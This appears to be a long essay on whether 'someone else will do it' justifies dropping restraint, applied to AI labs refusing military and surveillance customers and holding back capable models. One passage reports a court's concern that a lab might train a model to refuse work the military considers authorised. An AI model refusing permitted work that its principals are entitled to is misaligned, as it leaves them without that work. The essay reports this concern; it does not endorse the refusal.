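In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech offered people money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were young and healthy, and participants saw a picture of one and a video of how it would be killed. According to BioEdge, the mice were surplus to research and would all have died without the experiment. If a participant saved one, the experimenters bought it and housed it for the rest of its life.

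Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46% of 124 people who decided alone accepted a mouse's death for €10 or less. Others bargained as buyers and sellers in a market over money they would receive if a mouse died. In the market with several buyers and sellers, about 76% accepted a mouse's death for €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

Competitors who could step in seem to have made little difference to whether people traded. *Markets Tempt* quotes figures from the paper showing that 22% of traders never made a deal when one buyer faced one seller, and 24% never did when several competed. This counts against treating the result as evidence for the replacement excuse, even though a seller with competitors can expect the buyer to find another mouse.

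The market itself may not have been the cause either. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result, but noted that people in the market had decided repeatedly and those on their own only once. They ran additional treatments and traced the effect to repetition. Breyer and Weimann (2013) went further in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, arguing that the original results should be read in the opposite way. If repetition is the cause, a lab that faces the same tempting offer every few months may find it harder to keep refusing, though that is a large extrapolation from an experiment with mice.

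Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) later tested the excuse more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. Some participants decided alone whether to take money and have one mouse killed. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member chose the money. Significantly more people agreed to the killing in groups than alone. The researchers repeated the comparison in a second experiment, with a charity in place of the mice.

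An earlier paper on the group design, Falk and Szech's *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes*, reports that the less people thought their own decision mattered, the more likely they were to choose killing. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups and individuals, because people who wanted the money had a reason to convince themselves that refusing would make no difference. The paper also reports that many more mice died overall under the group rule.

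### How belief in replacement produces replacement

The group rule makes it possible to calculate what a refusal is worth. A member who refuses saves eight mice if all seven others refuse too, and otherwise saves none. If each of the others independently agrees to the killing with the same probability, the value of refusing is:

| Chance that each other member agrees | Chance that a refusal is decisive | Mice saved by refusing, on average |
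|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 3.8 |
| 25% | 13% | 1.1 |
| 46% | 1.3% | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.16% | 0.01 |

A person who decides alone saves one mouse by refusing. Refusing in a group does at least as much good if about a quarter of the others or fewer are likely to agree, so in that case being in a group is no excuse for agreeing. If 46% are likely to agree, which was the rate among people who decided alone in the 2013 experiment, refusing in a group does about a tenth as much good.

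Now suppose all eight members would give up the money to save one mouse, but not to save a tenth of one. If they expect one another to refuse, they all refuse and the mice live. If each expects about half of the others to take the money, they all take it and the mice die. The two groups differ only in what their members believe, and in both cases the outcome seems to confirm those beliefs.

AI labs in an assurance game can end up the same way, all selling a risky product because each believes someone else will. An observer would see full replacement and might conclude that restraint could never have worked. Kaplan's remark that stopping wouldn't help anyone may strengthen rivals' belief that others will go ahead, even if he was only describing what he expected.

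The belief that someone else will do it can't explain every case of replacement. Nearly half the people who decided alone took the money, even though the mouse's life depended only on them. A rival that sees nothing wrong with a product will sell it regardless of what it expects others to do.

A clear social norm may weaken the excuse. In Bartling and Özdemir's experiments, described in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), participants could turn down a profitable but harmful deal, but a competitor might then complete it. The 2017 working paper of the same title reports that people did not use the replacement excuse where a norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly where no such norm existed. The published abstract is more cautious, and describes the data only as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

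People don't always follow norms, either. *If I don't buy it, someone else will* cites an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues (2022) in which participants traded many units of a good, and the replacement excuse explained a complete breakdown of moral standards, including compliance with norms. So a norm probably protects restraint best when people can't easily tell themselves that someone else will ignore it. AI companies widely accept that they shouldn't help someone make a biological weapon, but they have no comparable norm against training a more capable model, so the excuse is likely to be more persuasive there.

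### A court rejects perfect substitution for coal

The American government used the replacement argument when it leased land for coal mining in Wyoming. The leases extended the life of two mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the leased coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of American emissions in 2008. By law, the Bureau of Land Management had to compare the environmental effects of granting the leases with those of refusing them. It concluded that emissions would not differ appreciably, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal if it refused.

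In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Bureau's assumption that other mines would replace the coal was arbitrary and capricious. The Bureau had cited no data showing that other mines could easily replace 230 million tons a year at a comparable price. It had said that the replacement coal would cost more, but had not considered that power companies might then burn less of it. One scenario in a government forecast the Bureau relied on had coal costing 52% more in 2030 and the country using 16% less of it.

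The judges added that they would have rejected the assumption even if the Bureau had offered enough data to choose between the options, because perfect substitution contradicts basic principles of supply and demand. The Tenth Circuit ordered the Bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force. It didn't estimate how much coal other mines would replace or require the Bureau to use an economic model to find out.

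### A court accepts substitution for resold oil

The Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie was at first more successful in its climate case against Shell. In 2021 a district court ordered the company to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning its products, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Shell appealed, arguing among other things that someone else would sell any fuel it didn't.

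About two-thirds of the customer emissions that Shell reported came from oil and gas it bought from other producers and resold. The order let Shell choose how to comply, so it could stop reselling some of this fuel. The producers would keep pumping, and another trader would deliver the fuel to the same customers.

In *Shell plc v. Milieudefensie* (2024), before the Hague Court of Appeal, Shell submitted reports by an economist who found that the 2001 bankruptcy of Enron, a large energy trader, affected the spot oil market for only a few months. This suggested that other traders had quickly taken over Enron's business. Milieudefensie replied that Shell was much harder to replace because it owned tankers, refineries and storage terminals and financed producers. The court was not persuaded by this reply, because Shell could sell less fuel while still offering those services, and a new seller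 could buy them from Shell or from others.

Milieudefensie's experts also cited research on what would happen if the United States stopped issuing licences to extract fossil fuels. For each unit of American production cut, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units, so other production would replace 40% to 80% of the cut. The Hague Court of Appeal considered this irrelevant because the research concerned production across a whole country, and other companies can replace one firm's lost sales more easily than lost production. The court also found it too speculative to assume that an order against Shell would discourage others from investing in fossil fuels.

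Substitution was only an additional reason for overturning the order. The court had already decided that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but that climate science doesn't establish a percentage for a particular company. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing in May 2026. In Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*, the group accuses Shell of contradicting itself by claiming both that a cut would endanger energy supplies and that other companies would fill the gap. The two claims are in tension, because the more of a company's withdrawn supply its rivals replace, the less its withdrawal can harm anyone.

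In June 2026 a Paris court ordered TotalEnergies to account for its customers' emissions (Euronews, *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions*, 2026). Milieudefensie says the court rejected an argument much like Shell's, but the group has an obvious interest in reading the ruling that way.

### Replacement has to be shown

The Dutch court's distinction between producing fuel and reselling it applies fairly well to AI. A lab that refuses a customer who could get an equally good model elsewhere resembles a trader who stops reselling oil. If the lab declines to train a model that no rival can yet build, it is closer to a producer who leaves the oil in the ground.

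The environmental groups had the burden of proof in both appeals. The Bureau still lost, because an American agency has to connect its decision to relevant data, and the Bureau had none to support its claim that other mines would fill the whole gap. In The Hague, Milieudefensie failed to show that limiting Shell's sales would reduce emissions, which mattered because Dutch law requires claimants to have something to gain from the order they seek. Both courts wanted evidence about the particular market, and neither would assume an answer about replacement without it.

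A lab that drops a safety promise because of its rivals is in much the same position as the Bureau. It should be able to name a rival that would do what it promised not to do, and give some evidence of how soon. Critics who say a lab's refusal would prevent harm also need evidence, especially when other companies already sell something equivalent.

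## Refusing military and surveillance customers

AI companies have publicly refused military or police customers several times, so outsiders can see who took the work and on what terms. Google left a Pentagon project in 2018, three companies pulled back from selling facial recognition to the police in 2020, and Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's contract terms in 2026.

### Google leaves Project Maven

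The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to use machine learning to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google worked on it as a subcontractor. After the press revealed this in March 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google's head of cloud computing, Diane Greene, told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

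Google published its AI principles a few days later. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications that JEDI required, so it might have dropped out even without the principles.

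Maven carried on without Google. Microsoft and Amazon also held subcontracts. Anduril, a young weapons company, had Maven work by about the time Google's contract ended, and Palantir, which sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies, had joined by the end of 2019. Google agreed to let the company taking over its part run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computers. Palantir now operates the system that grew out of the project, under a contract whose ceiling the Pentagon raised to about $1.3 billion in 2025, compared with the $9 million that Google had told its employees its own contract was worth.

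Within about a year, the Pentagon had replaced Google with these companies, none of which is known to have accepted a limit like Google's. How much time Maven lost in the changeover isn't publicly known. The refusal cost Google little at first, since the contract was tiny by its standards, and refusing also settled a damaging dispute with its staff. The cost rose later, as the military began to spend much more on AI.

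In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, attributed the change to global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but rules out no category of weapon. Within the year Google had a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million, and its Gemini model was running on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform.

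The pledge therefore lasted less than seven years. Google had made it under pressure from employees, and by 2025 that pressure was much weaker. In 2024, Google had dismissed about 50 workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Maven is good evidence that a military buyer can quickly find another supplier. Google's reversal is a different problem from replacement by a rival, because the company abandoned its own restraint.

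### Three companies stop selling facial recognition to the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies announced limits on their sale of facial recognition within four days. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed its use.

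Together they gave up little. Microsoft said it wasn't selling to police departments anyway. Amazon had few known police customers, and the best known, a sheriff's office in Oregon, stopped using Rekognition after the announcement. Most American police forces with facial recognition bought it from specialists such as NEC, Idemia, Rank One Computing and DataWorks Plus, which had no reason to leave their main business. Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs copied from the internet, also kept selling. In 2023 its chief executive said American police had run nearly a million searches on its system.

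Specialists such as NEC and Clearview already supplied most of the market, so they barely had to expand to fill the gap. That makes it hard to estimate from this case what share of the lost sales rivals replaced. Even if they replaced every one, the amount withdrawn was too small to show much about what would have happened if NEC and Clearview had stopped selling too.

The specialists' products also had the problems that had worried critics of the larger companies. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after software from DataWorks Plus matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred image from a shop camera. The arrest became public two weeks after the three announcements. Detroit eventually settled with him and agreed to restrict how its police use such matches.

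Laws did more than the companies to limit the remaining vendors. Boston banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in the same month as the announcements, Portland in Oregon followed in September, and Maine passed a strict state law the next year. San Francisco had already passed a ban in 2019, so the companies didn't start the trend, though their withdrawal may have made it easier for other legislators to join. Virginia and New Orleans each passed a near-total ban but relaxed it in 2022. The EU's AI Act now restricts live facial recognition by police in public places and forbids building databases by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet.

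A city that bans its police from using facial recognition removes a buyer, so there is no leakage to other vendors.

The companies' restraint had gaps. In 2023 journalists reported that IBM had won a contract worth about £55 million to build the British Home Office a biometrics platform that included face matching for immigration officers and the police. IBM maintained that this didn't break its promise, which covered only "general-purpose" facial recognition. Amazon's and Microsoft's promises covered only the police.

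### The terms Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is much better documented because it went to court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

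Anthropic had already loosened its usual rules for the Pentagon, whose version of the usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. That version had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and couldn't see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also worried that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to cover, so a promise to obey the law would still allow too much.

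In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. Here the customer was using the replacement argument as a bargaining threat. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, and said that otherwise he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it provide the model without restrictions.

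Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave departments such as Defense up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

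### Two courts disagree about the designation

A supply-chain designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products an adversary might sabotage or use for spying. The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company can't reach a model once the military has installed it. An email from Emil Michael, the official in charge of the talks, also undermined the government's case. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael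 wrote to Amodei about the contract wording, "I think we are very close here". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin permanently blocked this designation.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge under the other law and decided it differently. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war (the United States had attacked Iran the day after the designation). On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

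ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the question was the company's conduct, not its motives. Because Anthropic says it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, they reasoned, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design a future model to refuse work the military considered authorised and necessary. On this reading, building limits into a model can itself be grounds for excluding a supplier. That would affect any lab whose safeguards work through training, though the ruling concerns national-security purchasing and doesn't bar Anthropic from supplying the rest of the government.

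On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had overlooked evidence of retaliation, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court still hadn't decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

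None of these rulings requires the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, so a complete victory in court would end the punishment without restoring the Pentagon's business.

### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

OpenAI signed within hours, but the Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using Claude. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). The phase-out deadline passed in late August. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven, a system Palantir had built Claude into, had switched "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that soldiers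 using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Several people had told the BBC that the department was still using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran. That is compatible with Michael's figure only if the last 10% included important work. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that such models "are not just plug and play".

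A week later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). His company sells the system to the Pentagon, so he had an interest in saying this, and Michael was defending his own department's decision. One official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less satisfied. The official pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to tools missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison isn't evidence that the replacement models are worse.

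Seven months is quick for military procurement but slow for AI, where a leading model may have several successors in that time. A second replacement would probably take less time. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, and the Pentagon now has several suppliers. If one of them refuses something, the others will already have the clearances and connections that OpenAI and xAI had to wait for.

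### Whether the limits survived the change of vendor

When a customer replaces a vendor, the new contract may keep some of the old vendor's terms. The Pentagon has signed contracts with OpenAI, xAI and Google, and Hegseth's January order suggests that all three contain the "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI has disclosed the most about its terms.

Soon after its deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI published an extract of the contract, which allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, after heavy criticism, OpenAI said it had added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. By July it was describing the limits more categorically. In a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline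 Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company said its contracts allow no use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for "high-stakes automated decisions".

| Terms | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare |
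| The Pentagon's standard clause | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |
| OpenAI's contract, from its early extract and additions | No intentional domestic surveillance | No independent direction where existing rules require human control |
| OpenAI's contracts, as it summarised them in July | No mass domestic surveillance | No use to direct autonomous weapons systems |

The July summary closely resembles what Anthropic had asked for. If it is accurate, the Pentagon gave OpenAI roughly the limits it had just punished Anthropic for requesting, and rivals replaced Anthropic without allowing the uses it had refused. The earlier wording on weapons is weaker, because it rules out only what other rules already restrict. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons outright. A weapon that the policy permits to select its own targets would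 break Anthropic's terms but perhaps not that version of OpenAI's. A summary on a company's website also isn't enough to establish what the contract allows.

In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Anthropic later published his apology for the memo, which he said he had written within hours of the announcements. He had an obvious interest in belittling a rival's contract, just as OpenAI has an interest in praising it.

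Anthropic's refusal plausibly improved the terms of its replacement, OpenAI, though OpenAI might have won some limits anyway. The refusal may have helped because the dispute had put surveillance and autonomous weapons on front pages, and OpenAI strengthened its surveillance wording in the days when it was under most pressure to show that it hadn't simply signed what Anthropic wouldn't. There is less evidence about xAI and Google, but Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised such concerns suggests that at least some of them hadn't asked for similar limits.

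The limits may matter less in practice than the dispute implies, because a supplier that can't see how the military uses its model can't easily detect a breach. Anthropic's terms had the same problem.

The work that moved to rivals was mostly work that Anthropic wanted to keep, such as sorting intelligence and drafting briefings. The BBC's sources say analysts also used Claude and other models to identify possible military targets, and Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to an operation that one of its executives had asked about. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous killing, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any company's model for either. The replaced share is therefore close to 1 for ordinary military work but unknown for the refused uses, so the Pentagon's switch does not prove that Anthropic's restraint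 was futile.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic and what it gained

The direct loss was a contract worth up to $200 million, but the threat to Anthropic's other business was far larger. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that all the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made that estimate in a lawsuit where it had to show harm, and Lin's order in March prevented much of the predicted damage.

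The refusal also brought Anthropic support. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart that weekend, ahead of ChatGPT. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over her company's deal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Rivals' staff are scarce and expensive to hire, so their sympathy is useful to a lab that competes for recruits. But a burst of app downloads doesn't replace a government customer, and nobody has shown how many of the rivals' staff moved to Anthropic.

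Anthropic still had customers elsewhere in the US government. In April, according to press reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that by December a later version was available to approved cybersecurity teams across the American public sector through Amazon's government cloud. Organisations in an earlier trial said Mythos had helped them find at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, though Anthropic hasn't published how serious these were or how many have been fixed. Agencies were evidently reluctant to go without a capability they couldn't easily get elsewhere, even while the President's order to stop using the company's products was still in dispute. A lab is in a stronger position to refuse customers'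 demands when it offers something its rivals don't.

### Why the Pentagon can replace a supplier quickly

The earlier formula for the replaced share assumes many buyers, some of whom give up when the price rises. The Pentagon is a single buyer that has a large budget and strongly wants the work done, so a supplier's withdrawal barely reduces its demand. Unlike a police department that has lost Amazon as a supplier, it can also impose the same terms on every vendor. After Hegseth's January order, a company that disliked one clause had to win an exception or lose all its Pentagon business, including work it didn't object to.

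The Pentagon also has several suppliers of roughly equal quality. In 2018 many companies could provide the image recognition that Maven needed. By 2026 at least three American labs besides Anthropic had models good enough for most military work and wanted the business.

Retaliation further strengthens the buyer. Google lost only the contract when it left Maven, but Anthropic faced the loss of every customer that also sold to the military, a much harder risk for a board to accept. Trade associations for other government contractors told the California court that their members feared the same treatment. If several labs insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon couldn't get better terms elsewhere, but each lab would have to trust the others not to sign first. By punishing the first lab to refuse, the government made it riskier for a second to do the same. A high replaced share in this market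 is therefore partly a result of the buyer's own actions, and it would probably be lower if the courts ultimately ruled out that kind of punishment.

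## Holding back models and delaying training

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models that already existed. But when a lab holds back a model that no rival can match, a rival has to build an equally good one before it can fill the gap. Outsiders can often tell roughly how long that takes, because labs announce their models and other people test them.

The table lists the best-known cases and refers to two stages of training. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. *Reinforcement learning* comes later, when the model practises tasks and the training process rewards good results.

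| Held back | How long | Who matched it, and when | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version of GPT-2, a text generator (OpenAI, 2019) | 9 months | Two students, after 6 months | Research on misuse, a detector |
| LaMDA, a chatbot (Google, 2021) | 22 months | Character.AI after 16 months, ChatGPT after 18 | Internal testing, a small public trial |
| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | 10 to 12 months | ChatGPT, after 6 to 8 months | Safety research |
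| Claude Mythos (Anthropic, 2026) | 4 months | GPT-5.5 came close on hacking tests in about 3 months, GLM-5.3 in about 8 | Fixing software flaws, better safeguards |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models (summer 2026) | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | No finished model to match | Isolation, monitoring, alignment |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models (September 2026) | 11 days | No finished model to match | Attacking and repairing its own defences |
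| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, planned for October 2026) | No new date given | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model (November 2026) | At least 6 weeks | Too early to tell | Security, alignment |

### Three systems from before ChatGPT

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It published a small version but kept back the full one, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November.

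OpenAI had described how it built GPT-2, so others could copy the method. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's lead therefore lasted about six months, and the last three months of its delay kept little from anyone.

Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, had said in June that he would release his own copy. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, partly because he wanted AI developers to have a habit of caution before someone built a dangerous model. OpenAI's restraint changed what he did, but the Brown students still released their copy, and that was enough to end the delay.

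During the nine months, outside researchers studied how people might misuse GPT-2, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have helped, but the danger was probably small to begin with. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight, though he thinks the worry was reasonable at the time.

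Google demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from the public, saying it didn't yet meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of its creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had wanted to release it. They left to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Google followed in March 2023 with Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA. Some of the rivals who released chatbots while Google held back were therefore its own former employees.

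Anthropic says it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and what the public could already use had narrowed. This is Anthropic's own account, but the reasoning is sound, because keeping a similar chatbot private achieved much less once ChatGPT was available to everyone.

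OpenAI has said that the model underlying ChatGPT finished training in early 2022. For much of that year, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had a capable chatbot or the means to make one, but none of them offered it to everyone. Anthropic couldn't have delayed public chatbots by itself, since Google or OpenAI could have launched one at any time. But if it had released Claude that summer, the commercial rush that followed ChatGPT might have started several months earlier. Each lab's restraint had an effect only because the other two were also waiting, for different reasons.

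### The lead that Anthropic gave up with Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), which reports a post by Amodei. Anthropic held them back because they were skilled at finding unknown flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. In April it announced a version called Claude Mythos Preview and let selected organisations use it for cyber defence. The roughly 50 partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*

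Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was answering a critic who doubted the company's commitment to safety, so he had a reason to stress how much Anthropic had given up.

The size of the lead depends on the test. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, Mythos scored 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 58%. On the 2026 US mathematical olympiad problems, they scored about 98% and 95%.

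Mythos's lead looks small on a combined measure. The research organisation Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single index, and the writer Ramez Naam tried to place Mythos on it. He found that Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether this analysis means much. Mowshowitz thinks it does, but he expects Mythos to share the weaknesses that lowered earlier Claude models' scores on the index, which would make its lead look smaller than it was.

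The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested the skill that had worried Anthropic. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, compares Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two simulated company networks that have no active defences. Mythos completed a 32-step attack on the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But Mythos also completed an attack on the second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

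AISI also gave the models shorter tasks, including six that it estimated would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and always solved the sixth when AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. Both models were close to the maximum score, so these tasks couldn't have revealed a large lead even if Anthropic had one.

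If GPT-5.5 counts as a match, Anthropic's lead in this skill was about three months at most, and shorter if OpenAI had the model well before AISI published its results. In that case, the last of the four months would have added little. If the second network is the better test, Anthropic was still ahead in May. The version of Mythos in these results was also newer and stronger than the one AISI had first tested. Anthropic kept improving the model while withholding it from the public.

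### Who would have used Mythos

Anthropic released Mythos in June with stronger safeguards against hacking, so a criminal still couldn't freely use everything the model could do. The risk of misuse may therefore depend more on when someone offers the same skill without effective safeguards than on when a second careful company catches up.

In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer can't block requests. By Anthropic's account, a nearly equal model without enforceable limits therefore existed about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, and about six months after the Glasswing partners (the 50 or so organisations with early access) began looking for flaws to fix.

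Those six months have some value even if replacement was complete by the end of them. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 in October can't exploit a flaw that a partner fixed in May, as long as the people who run the software have installed the fix. The value of the head start depends on how many serious flaws the partners found and fixed before October that attackers would otherwise have discovered, and no public count separates those out.

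According to the software blog Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. That is still far from general access, but a company that withholds a model for security reasons also has to keep intruders out.

### Catching up without being prompted

OpenAI may well have made the same progress without Anthropic's delay. When Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was already describing a huge new model code-named Spud. Labs commit to projects of that size many months ahead, so OpenAI had almost certainly started before it could know what Anthropic would do with Mythos. In the economic sense, a rival replaces forgone activity only if it does something it wouldn't otherwise have done. This distinction doesn't affect when a second lab has the capability, because the capability arrives either way. But it matters for the claim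 that restraint spurs rivals on, which the Mythos case doesn't support.

Big Technology reports that OpenAI also planned to offer a forthcoming cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners. But Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos. Muse Spark ranked fourth on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind models that people could already use, so it didn't give people the capabilities Anthropic was withholding.

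R&D World argues that a shortage of computing power probably also influenced Anthropic's decision to wait. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software, and its chatbot had been available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve Mythos to everyone, part of the four-month delay was due to limited capacity rather than restraint. Amodei attributes the delay to safeguards. Both explanations could be true, and only Anthropic's internal records could show how much each contributed.

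### How long leads last

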